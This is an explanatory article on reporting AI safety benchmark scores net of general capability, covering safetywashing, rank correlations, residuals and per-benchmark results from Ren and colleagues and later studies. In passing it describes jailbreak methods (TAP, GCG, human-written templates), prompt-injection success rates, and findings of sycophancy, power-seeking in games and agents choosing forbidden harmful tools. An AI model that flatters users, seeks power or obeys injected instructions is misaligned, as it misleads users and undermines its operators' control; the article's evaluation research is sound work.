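# Separating AI safety scores from general capability: adjusted scores, trade-off plots and benchmark design

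## Why safety scores are reported net of capability

Developers of large language models publish scores on standard safety tests alongside scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Scores on many of the safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a better safety score may reflect a more capable model rather than additional work on safety. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways of reporting safety scores net of capability, which means removing the part of a score that general capability accounts for, or at least showing it separately.

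The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) is a typical case. It compares a smaller and a larger model from the Korean company Naver on two tests grouped under "harmlessness". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which many people hold false beliefs, the larger model scored 69.5 and the smaller one 64.1. The second test measured the toxicity of the text a model writes when completing prompts about social groups. The two models barely differed on it (0.0317 for the larger and 0.0320 for the smaller, where lower is better). The report multiplies truthfulness by one minus toxicity to get a single score, which was 62.1 for the smaller model and 67.3 for the larger. It states that the largest model showed "significantly higher safety levels" than the other models in the comparison.

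Almost all of that rise came from TruthfulQA. The formula also put Meta's Llama 2 70B 12 points above Llama 2 13B on harmlessness, even though the 70B model wrote the most toxic text of the ten models compared. The 13B model had given weaker answers on TruthfulQA. The larger HyperCLOVA X was also better than the smaller one at most other things. It scored 81.7 on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 62.5 for the smaller model, and 68.0 compared with 56.6 on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether Naver did anything extra to make the larger model safe.

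### Benchmarks, base models and fine-tuned models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. A safety benchmark measures a property that people count as safety in this way. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), many consist of prompts asking for unsafe information or illegal advice. An evaluator, often another trained model, judges each reply safe or unsafe, mostly by whether the model refused. Others are more like exams, such as *TruthfulQA* (2021), for which Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions in 38 categories. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and another is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot.

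Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model on a much smaller set of data, such as examples of good replies or people's judgements of which reply is better. Much of the deliberate safety work happens in this stage. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives an example in which an early fine-tuned version wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when asked, while a version with further safety training refused.

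Scores on a safety benchmark can rise without any safety fine-tuning. Meta tested the Llama 2 base models, before safety fine-tuning, in four sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose with size, from 33.3% to 41.9%, 43.5% and 50.2%. The share of toxic output on another test showed no trend, at 21.3%, 26.1%, 21.2% and 24.6%. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuned models of three sizes. In its table of safety benchmarks, TruthfulQA scores rose with size from 43.7 to 50.3 and 51.6, while average toxicity got slightly worse.

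Safety and capability scores probably correlate because the benchmarks draw on the same skills. On both kinds of test, a model must understand the question, recall relevant facts and follow the required format. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports an average correlation of 67.5% between pairs of capability benchmarks. Scores on a safety test made of questions with right answers can easily correlate with these benchmarks too, as can scores on some tests of behaviour. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models that operate a computer plan long tasks safely, models that followed instructions better generally had higher safety rates, although the rates exclude attempts in which execution failed.

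### Rank correlation, the fitted line and the residual

The remedies rest on three statistical ideas, which Naver's published figures are enough to show. The table lists the ten models that have both a TruthfulQA score and an MMLU score, used here to measure capability. The last two columns are calculated from the others as an illustration, and Naver did not publish them.

| Model | MMLU (rank) | TruthfulQA (rank) | Predicted TruthfulQA | Residual |
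|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 69.27 (1) | 64.01 (3) | 65.74 | −1.73 |
| HyperCLOVA X, larger | 67.98 (2) | 69.52 (1) | 64.88 | +4.64 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 65.25 (3) | 62.55 (5) | 63.05 | −0.50 |
| EEVE 10.8B | 63.31 (4) | 63.77 (4) | 61.75 | +2.02 |
| HyperCLOVA X, smaller | 56.59 (5) | 64.14 (2) | 57.26 | +6.88 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.97 (6) | 57.33 (6) | 56.85 | +0.48 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.46 (7) | 50.31 (7) | 56.51 | −6.20 |
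| KORani 13B | 49.59 (8) | 48.96 (8) | 52.58 | −3.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.20 (9) | 43.45 (9) | 50.32 | −6.87 |
| Falcon 7B | 27.30 (10) | 42.59 (10) | 37.69 | +4.90 |

Rank correlation measures how far two tests put the same models in the same order. It is 1 when the orders agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The usual version, Spearman's, starts from the difference *d* between each model's two ranks:

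ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here the bottom five models have the same ranks on both tests. The squared differences in rank add up to 18, which for *n* = 10 models gives a Spearman correlation of 0.89, written as 89% in some papers. One could come close to guessing a model's rank on the truthfulness test from its score on a general exam.

The fitted line turns this association into a prediction. It is the straight line through the ten points that makes the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible in total. For these models it is

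predicted TruthfulQA = 19.4 + 0.67 × MMLU

so each additional point on MMLU goes with about two thirds of a point on TruthfulQA. The residual is what remains when one subtracts the predicted score from the actual one. A positive residual means that a model is more truthful than its MMLU score would lead one to expect.

Subtracting the score that the line predicts reverses the ranking of the two HyperCLOVA X models. The larger model scores 5.4 points higher on TruthfulQA, but the line predicts a rise of 7.6 points from its better MMLU score, so its residual is lower (4.6 against 6.9). Both residuals may be inflated, because MMLU is in English and may understate the general ability of models that Naver built with particular attention to Korean. The line also depends on which models are included. Without Falcon 7B, which lies far from the rest, the residual becomes 2.5 for the larger model and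 8.1 for the smaller one.

### Differential safety progress and safetywashing

The idea that safety research should show a gain beyond what capability brings goes back at least to Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They imagined two attempts to improve on a model A. Models B and C both do better than A on a safety metric, but only C is also more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika called general capability gained as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal a "capabilities externality", and argued that it makes model C's overall effect hard to judge. A more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, but it can also do more damage, by itself or in the hands of someone malicious.

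Truthfulness was one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest. The rest of the field already pursues accuracy, so they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. Their general standard was that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default. Applying it meant measuring a method's effect on both a safety metric and a correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In their image classifier example, more accurate models were also better at detecting anomalous inputs, but some methods improved detection without any comparable gain in accuracy.

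Differential safety progress is improvement in safety beyond what the usual growth of capability would bring. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the idea of improving safety "differentially".

A few weeks later, *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, introduced a word for the opposite practice, adapted from "greenwashing". Scholl's broad concern was that as the field attracted money and attention, people would have more reason to present their projects as helpful to safety when they were not. Hendrycks replied under the post that this was why he and Mazeika had introduced "X-Risk Sheets", a questionnaire for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk.

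In 2024, Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, gave "safetywashing" a narrower, measurable meaning, which is presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. They computed the correlation between safety benchmarks and capability across dozens of models and found that it was high for about half of the benchmarks. They contrasted AI with ordinary computing, where people can readily tell an improvement in speed from an improvement in security. In AI models, capability and safety improvements are so entangled that a developer can confuse them in good faith. The causes of safetywashing they describe include corporate publicity, grant applications written to appeal to safety funders, and readers' tendency to treat anything from a safety team as safety research.

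Safety improvements that come only from general capability still benefit people. A user who asks whether coughing stops a heart attack is better off with a true answer, whatever made the model give it. So whether a score needs adjusting depends on what someone wants to learn from it.

### What the score is for

There are five main remedies. Benchmark designers can report how strongly their scores correlate with capability across a panel, meaning the set of models in the calculation. Analysts can subtract the safety score that capability predicts from the actual score and publish the residual. They can also plot safety against capability, so that readers can find the models with the best combinations of the two. Developers can compare versions of one model built from the same base, so that safety training varies while capability stays roughly constant. Designers can also rebuild the test so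 that its scores stay flat as capability rises.

The residual can badly mislead a company that wants to know which model is safer to deploy. In the table above, Falcon 7B has a slightly higher residual than the larger HyperCLOVA X, but its TruthfulQA score is 27 points lower, so a company that cared about true answers would not prefer it. The unadjusted score is the natural starting point for this choice, and a plot can also show how much capability the company would give up.

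A single unadjusted score is still a poor guide to safety, because capability can distort it in either direction. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of such scores for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out. On R-Judge, a test of judging records of what agents did, it was the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless records as harmless. The AgentHarm score does not include whether the model refused, so a model that tries to do harm and fails for lack of skill can appear safe.

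A regulator or funder may instead ask which developer did more for safety. Answering that requires estimating what the score would have been without the safety work. Residuals offer one way to estimate this across developers, but they can remove real gains where safety work and capability arrived together. Comparing models trained from the same base is more direct. Meta trained six variants of Llama 2 with the same helpfulness data (about 0.9 million samples) and increasing amounts of safety data (from none to about 0.1 million samples). This design separates the effect of safety training from the effect of a bigger model. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the helpfulness score stayed about level, although Meta's own scoring models produced both scores and the variants with more safety data also refused more harmless requests.

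The correlation between safety and capability scores also helps researchers decide what to work on, because it suggests which problems will remain as models improve. Ren and colleagues argued that if a good safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, the problem it measures will probably shrink as models grow, and safety researchers should work on something else. Two recent benchmarks suggest problems that may remain. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models tend to do rather than what they can do, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, scores capability and harm avoidance separately. Between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the capability score rose by 0.71, while the harm-avoidance score fell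 by 0.09.

Such figures describe only the models tested, and they can change sign. When Lin and colleagues introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a version 60 times smaller, apparently because larger models had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. Larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version. Scoring explains part of the contrast with Llama 2, because Meta required answers to be informative as well as true, and larger models were already more informative in 2021. But Naver used a multiple-choice version, and the larger models in each family still scored higher, though Naver first showed each model five worked examples, which Lin and colleagues suspected would overstate truthfulness. In 2021 a researcher could reasonably have expected false beliefs to get worse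 as models grew, but within about two years the published scores showed the opposite trend.

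## How a benchmark's correlation with capability is measured

The example of Naver's models used a single exam, MMLU, to measure general ability. Any one exam tests only some skills, and a developer can train a model specifically to do well on it. Ren and colleagues therefore combined twelve tests into one capability score. They then measured each safety benchmark's capability correlation, which is how closely its ranking of models matches the ranking by that score.

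### From twelve tests to one capability score

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues made one for 27 base models and another for 26 chat models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Anyone can download these models, which range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. They left closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o out of the main analysis because they could not easily obtain the probabilities that such models assign to possible answers.

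Four of the twelve tests measure common sense: PIQA (everyday physics), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), Winogrande (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and COPA (cause and effect). MMLU, MedQA (medicine) and ARC Challenge (school science) are exams. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems. LogiQA tests logical reasoning about a text, LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, and BBH is a mixture of hard tasks.

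The researchers standardised each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has mean 0 and variance 1. Otherwise the tests with the widest spread of scores would dominate. They then applied principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights, whose squares must add up to 1, form the first principal component. Writing *z* for a standardised score and *w* for a weight, the capability score of model *i* is

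score*ᵢ* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ,₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ,₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ,₁₂

or, in matrix form, (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*, where *B* is the standardised table. A test gets more weight the more closely its scores follow those of the others. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), by adamk, Ren and colleagues, a LessWrong post about the study, asked why they had not simply averaged the scores. The author adamk thought the weights more principled but suspected that an average would give very similar results.

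The first component captured 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. Twelve standardised tests have a total variance of 12, so the chat models' capability score accounts for about 8.5 units, compared with 1 for a single test. The 70.8% figure follows almost directly from the average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70.2%, of the variance. A high percentage therefore means that the twelve tests mostly rank models alike, and it would probably be lower for a more varied set of tests.

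Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score (4.85) and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model the lowest (−7.56). Zero is the average of the panel, so the scores have no meaning outside it. Llama 3 8B (1.10) scored almost the same as Llama 2 70B (1.21), a previous-generation model nearly nine times its size.

### Adding the safety scores

Before calculating any correlation, Ren and colleagues turned every safety score so that higher means safer. For attacks that try to make a model produce harmful text, for instance, they counted the share that failed instead of the share that succeeded. The formula is then

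capability correlation = Spearman correlation, across models, of (capability score, safety score)

The correlation uses only the models' ranks, so it doesn't matter whether a benchmark reports percentages or points, but the sign depends on whether a higher score means a safer model. On WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, more correct answers mean a lower safety score. The correlation for its biology questions was −87.5% among chat models, because more capable models answered more of them correctly.

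The researchers also ran a parallel calculation with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Where developers had not published a figure, they estimated it as

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would come to 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute does not depend on anyone's choice of capability tests, so this second correlation helps to answer the complaint that a safety test merely resembles the twelve in format. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA the two calculations agreed closely, at 81.2% with the capability score and 83.1% with compute. They are far from independent, though. Among base models the capability score itself had a correlation of 96.5% with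 compute, and developers who can afford more compute may also spend more on safety.

### High and low correlations

Ren and colleagues offer two reference points for judging a correlation. One is the 81.5% correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance exams. The other is the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which is 67.5% with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. If a safety benchmark correlates with capability about this strongly, they consider it hardly distinct from a capability test. They treat anything below 40% as low, which means that capability accounts for at most 16% of the variance in ranks. They set no exact boundary for "high", and call 57.8% moderate.

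The 67.5% describes correlations between pairs of single tests, so it is not quite comparable to a safety benchmark's correlation with a composite of twelve tests. Much of the individual tests' noise cancels out in the composite. The twelve tests have an average correlation of 83% with the chat models' capability score, from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA, but that average is somewhat inflated because each test is part of the score. A fair standard for an outside test probably lies between 67.5% and 83%. TruthfulQA's 81.2% would be high by either figure and is close to the 83.2% of MMLU, one of the twelve tests.

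Ren and colleagues count negative correlations as low. This makes sense if the worry is safetywashing, because a developer cannot advertise a score that falls as models improve. But a strong negative correlation, such as WMDP's, still means that capability largely predicts the score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether individual benchmarks measure what their names suggest, so it ignores the sign and compares only the strength of correlations.

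A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues stress. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have an expected correlation of zero. The correlation can also be low because a test is too easy to separate models. On MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, most models scored around 100%, so chance could determine their ranking.

Another check is whether safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as bias or refusal. Within a group, model rankings on the safety benchmarks were often only weakly correlated. Wang and colleagues found something similar in their audit of tests for agents, where the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and they declined to infer a common safety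 factor. Benchmarks like these may measure different but real aspects of safety, or mostly noise, and their correlation with capability cannot show which.

The correlation also depends on which models are tested. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, which alone could produce a correlation. The same reader noted that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with special safety training. Adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link and that they depend on the choice of models and capability tests. He thought the method made most sense within one class of models, trained with similar techniques. On CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotypes, the correlation was −31.6% among base models and 28.5% among chat models, though with so few models some of that difference may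 be due to chance.

### Correlation and slope

Suppose two safety tests rank ten models in exactly the order of their capability. Scores range from 30 to 80 on the first test and from 70 to 71 on the second. Both tests have a Spearman correlation of 100% with capability, but only the first has score differences large enough for a developer to advertise.

The study touches on this in one of its diagrams, which describes a benchmark as usable for safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a high slope. The commenter nostalgebraist objected under the LessWrong post that the methods section never defines slope, and that the two quantities overlap. For an ordinary straight-line fit,

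slope = *r* × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

where *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Once the correlation is known and the capability scale is fixed, the slope adds only how widely the safety scores are spread. Nostalgebraist suggested either reporting that spread directly, next to the correlation, or reporting the slope alone, since what matters for safetywashing is how much a score rises when capability does.

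Adamk replied that he and his co-authors had not thought very closely about the choice, and had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure for all benchmarks. He personally agreed that spread was the more natural way to make the point. If models of very different capability all score about the same, a method that really improves safety will probably stand out, even if the correlation is high. He added that this is usually but not always true, and that scores may also be close together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

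A correlation doesn't show how much scores differ between models, so it helps to report their range too, which takes little extra work once the scores have been collected. This matters for negative correlations as well. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harmful conduct in text adventure games, the correlation with capability was around −50% among chat models, but the scores barely changed from one model to another. The correlation alone would suggest that behaviour gets much worse as capability increases.

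### The recommendations

Adamk and colleagues limit their argument to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, which they call "hill-climbing" benchmarks. They exclude "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some threshold of capability. For example, a test of whether a model could help someone plan a cyberattack should track capability, so a high correlation is not a flaw. The same questions can serve both purposes. A company might use WMDP to measure a model's knowledge, while a researcher might use it to measure how much of that knowledge a new method removes.

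The first of the study's three recommendations for hill-climbing benchmarks is that anyone who publishes a new safety evaluation should measure and report its capability correlation. Ren and colleagues argue that one cannot predict this correlation from the subject of the test, and they list plausible arguments in both directions for several areas of safety, such as bias and truthfulness. *PropensityBench* follows the advice, but its low correlation is not strictly comparable with theirs because it is a Pearson correlation and uses a single Elo score (a rating of the kind used in chess) to measure capability. Such figures would be more useful if researchers calculated them the same way.

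Benchmark designers should measure properties that do not correlate with general capability. Developers should claim improved safety only if they have made differential progress, meaning that safety improved more than their capability gains would predict. They should also recheck existing benchmarks as training methods change, because correlations can shift within a few years, as TruthfulQA's did.

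These recommendations are in some tension with the ideal described in the post, which is to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. If someone found such a technique and every developer adopted it, good safety benchmarks would become more correlated with capability, and by the study's own criteria they would then look like capability tests. A high correlation may therefore mean either that a benchmark never measured anything separate from capability or that developers have found a way to make safety improve with scale.

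### Why not rely on adjusted scores?

One could keep the existing benchmarks and ask researchers to test safety methods on the same model or report scores that control for capability. Ren and colleagues think such norms are too weak. If a safety score becomes popular and rises with capability, developers will be under pressure to raise it in the easiest way. The main example comes from image recognition.

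Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, spoiled ordinary photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. Their basic score divides a model's errors on the damaged images by those of AlexNet, an older model, and averages the result over the kinds of damage. They also proposed a relative version, which first subtracts each model's errors on clean images. For each kind of damage it is

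relative corruption error = Σ(*E*damaged − *E*clean) / Σ(*E*damaged, AlexNet − *E*clean, AlexNet)

where the sums run over the five levels of severity. The two versions told different stories. From AlexNet to the newer ResNet-50, the basic score improved from 100 to 76.7 (lower is better), while errors on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change, or even a slight decline in robustness. The newer model made fewer mistakes on damaged images largely because it made fewer mistakes on all images.

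Ren and colleagues say that later work drifted away from such measures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give this some support in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They observed that papers typically cited higher accuracy on a robustness test as evidence of greater robustness. After evaluating 204 models, they concluded that higher ordinary accuracy explained the improvement in many cases. But they also proposed an adjusted measure, "effective robustness", which is a model's accuracy on the robustness test beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

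*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image model CLIP and which Ren and colleagues cite for the drift, used this measure and reported large gains in effective robustness. So the norm lapsed in much of the field, but others soon revived it in a different form. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that research on detecting unfamiliar inputs commonly holds the model constant. This history shows that norms are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they always fail.

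BBQ, a test of social bias in language models, has one set of ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there is not enough information to tell, and a second set where the text provides the answer. The second set is a reading test that the designers included for comparison, and its capability correlation among chat models was 76.8%. Ren and colleagues nonetheless found Google DeepMind using this second set as a safety metric. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in commercial releases, although its ranking of models was closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests.

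Ren and colleagues prefer to design benchmarks whose main score already excludes capability, so that later users don't have to adjust for it themselves. Their example is a calibration measure that omits the part of an older score that mostly reflects accuracy. This approach works best when a benchmark has only one score. In BBQ, scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, but developers could still quote scores on the other set of questions.

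## Which kinds of safety benchmark track capability

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined rose with capability, though this varied widely by type of test. The table gives their results for chat models, with all scores adjusted so that higher means safer. The last column repeats the calculation using training compute instead of the capability score. The strongest models in the panel were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, so the figures describe an earlier generation. The table leaves out calibration measures and tests built from items that fooled an earlier model, such as ANLI and ImageNet-A.

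| Category | Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| | Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| | Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |
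| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Altered text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| | TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| | GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |

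### Preferred answers and correct answers

People tend to prefer the answer of the more capable model, which affects two benchmarks that researchers have treated as tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its operators want. On MT-Bench, a language model grades the answers to 80 questions with follow-ups, using criteria chosen to match people's preferences. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's Elo rating. Even among base models, which have had no training in conversation, MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 64.2% with capability, and some of the best base models outscored many chat models.

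Defenders of alignment research can reply that alignment concerns whether people can direct a model towards a goal at all, which is separate from how much the model can do. Ren and colleagues answer that if dangerous failures of this kind persist in more capable models, these tests fail to capture them. The Arena has since taken on the opposite role in *PropensityBench*, which compares safety with general capability as measured by the Arena's ratings, now published as LMArena.

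GPQA and QuALITY come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Researchers could use such questions to study whether a non-expert can get reliable answers out of an expert model. But a model's score measures only how many questions it got right. QuALITY scores had an 88.8% correlation with capability, the highest in the table.

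TruthfulQA is a less obvious example of a benchmark that tracks capability. In 2024 the correlation between its scores and capability was 69.7% among base models, and truthfulness rose more steeply with capability among chat models. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to catch models repeating popular errors, so base models might have been expected to repeat more of these errors as they got better at imitating human text.

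None of this is much evidence about honesty, meaning whether a model's statements match its beliefs. A model that gives a false answer on TruthfulQA may not know the true one, so we can't tell from the score whether the model is ignorant or deceitful.

### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for attacks, has the strongest negative correlations with capability because correct answers lower the safety score. It does not measure whether a user can obtain this knowledge from the model. A model may know how to make a pathogen more dangerous and still refuse to explain it, so a developer could greatly improve a model's safeguards without changing its WMDP score. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems for safety, includes safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a collection of 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, which drew on TechCrunch's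 reporting, these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

### Bias

The three main bias tests correlated fairly weakly with capability in 2024. CrowS-Pairs measures whether a model finds stereotyped sentences more probable than similar ones. Discrim-Eval changes the age, gender or race of a person in decisions such as who receives an organ transplant or a scholarship. CrowS-Pairs had a correlation of 28.5% with the capability score but only 2.8% with compute, so even this weak positive correlation depends on the measure of capability used.

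Other bias tests correlated strongly with capability. Winogender, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns, had a correlation of 75.6%. Models also have to work out whom a pronoun refers to in Winogrande, one of the twelve capability tests. BBQ's second set of questions, where the text provides the answer, had a correlation of 76.8%. Anyone claiming that bias scores are independent of capability therefore needs to specify the test and, for BBQ, the set of questions.

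Ren and colleagues also describe an argument that bias should resolve itself as models improve, because they will understand concepts such as racism better and people can then instruct them not to be biased. The correlation of −37.3% on BBQ's ambiguous questions does not support this argument, but it also does not show that better understanding makes bias worse, especially as the correlation with compute was only −17.5%.

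### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

AdvGLUE takes ordinary language tasks and adds typing errors, substituted words and irrelevant sentences that make models fail. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, close to the 61.7% that Ren and colleagues found for the unaltered tasks, so the alterations did little to make this robustness test measure anything separate from capability. AdvGLUE++, which uses stronger attacks, had a lower correlation of 45.8%.

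Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds on HarmBench, a set of 410 kinds of illegal or harmful behaviour, using attacks developed on other models. The first kind was a set of 1,405 human-written templates collected from real use. In the second, TAP, an attacking model keeps refining its prompts. The third, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a harmful answer more probable. More capable models tended to resist these attacks slightly less well. One possible reason is that understanding a convoluted prompt and producing a usable harmful answer both take skill. The correlations between resistance and compute were even weaker, from −9.2% to −22.5%.

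Among newer models the direction seems different, at least for agents. *LPS-Bench* covers nine kinds of risk in 570 test cases. Four arise from vague or mistaken instructions given by a well-meaning user, and five from someone deliberately trying to misuse or mislead the agent. The agents work with simulated tools, such as a file system or a booking site, which return prepared responses. A language model then judges the whole record of what the agent did, so a task with a harmless result can still count as unsafe because of a step along the way. In a check of 210 records on which two human judges agreed, the automated judge gave the same verdict on 202. The score for each kind of risk is

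safe rate = safe records / (safe records + unsafe records)

Records of failed execution are left out unless the agent had already done something unsafe.

Among the 13 models, those that followed instructions better generally had higher safe rates. The average safe rate for the five adversarial risks ranged from 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 95.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *LPS-Bench* attributes the clearer trend among commercial models to a likely combination of instruction-following, safety tuning and better reasoning. These factors are hard to separate in a comparison like this because the companies with the strongest models have often also spent the most on safety training.

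Some comparisons suggest that safety training matters a good deal. GPT-5 resisted 37.3% of prompt injections, which are instructions written to override an agent's rules, and its successor GPT-5.1 resisted 98.5%. An ordinary gain in capability seems unlikely to explain such a large jump from one release to the next. DeepSeek V3.2 resisted none of the attacks, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, resisted 6.0%.

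The trend also nearly disappears on the risk of false assumptions, where an instruction leaves out an important detail and a safe agent asks about it before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a safe rate of only 5.9%, and GPT-5.1 had the highest, at 26.5%. Both models did far better against deliberate attacks.

Prompt injection can also reach an agent through a web page or file containing hidden instructions. iAfrica reports that on Gray Swan's tracker, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. This again fits either explanation, since closed models may be more capable, better defended or both. The 2024 panel consisted entirely of open-weight models, which may be one reason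 its jailbreak correlations had the opposite sign.

### Moral knowledge, power-seeking and sycophancy

ETHICS tests whether a model can identify moral considerations in everyday situations, and its scores have an 82.2% correlation with general capability. This does not necessarily mean that more intelligent systems will be more moral. Ren and colleagues observe that a sociopath may understand morality perfectly well and still not act on it. They also note that the usual support for expecting more intelligent systems to be more moral is a positive correlation between intelligence and cooperative behaviour in humans.

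The two behavioural tests in the same area correlated negatively with capability. The correlation for MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and harmful conduct, was −49.9%. Ren and colleagues call this low, although it is larger in size than their 40% limit, because they count negative correlations as low. They also call the correlation for sycophancy low in one passage, but describe it as significantly negative in their conclusion.

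Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The 2024 test measured how often a model repeated an answer the user had indicated they preferred, and more capable models did this more often. One explanation is fine-tuning. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, note that training on human judgements can encourage sycophancy when people reward agreeable answers. Fine-tuning is probably not the whole explanation, because the correlation among base models was almost the same, at −65.6%.

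Phan and colleagues also measured sycophancy in nine current models. They asked each model for the probability of an uncertain event, then asked again after the user had stated a view or disclosed an investment that depended on the outcome. The score is the change in the average estimate divided by the largest change possible in that direction. For example, a model whose average estimate rose from 60% to 64% when the user expected the event to happen would score 4/40, or 10%.

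GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shifted least, by 9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 10%. Kimi K3 shifted by 20% and DeepSeek's model by 35%. If the 2024 pattern still held, we would expect the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the most sycophantic of the nine. The two tests measure different things, and nine models are too few to establish a new trend, but the 2024 result is a poor guide to current models.

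### Dangerous shortcuts under pressure

*PropensityBench* took its biological and chemical hazards from WMDP but tested whether models would use dangerous tools when given them. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain what damage it would do. Since either tool would complete the task, the choice between them should not depend on skill.

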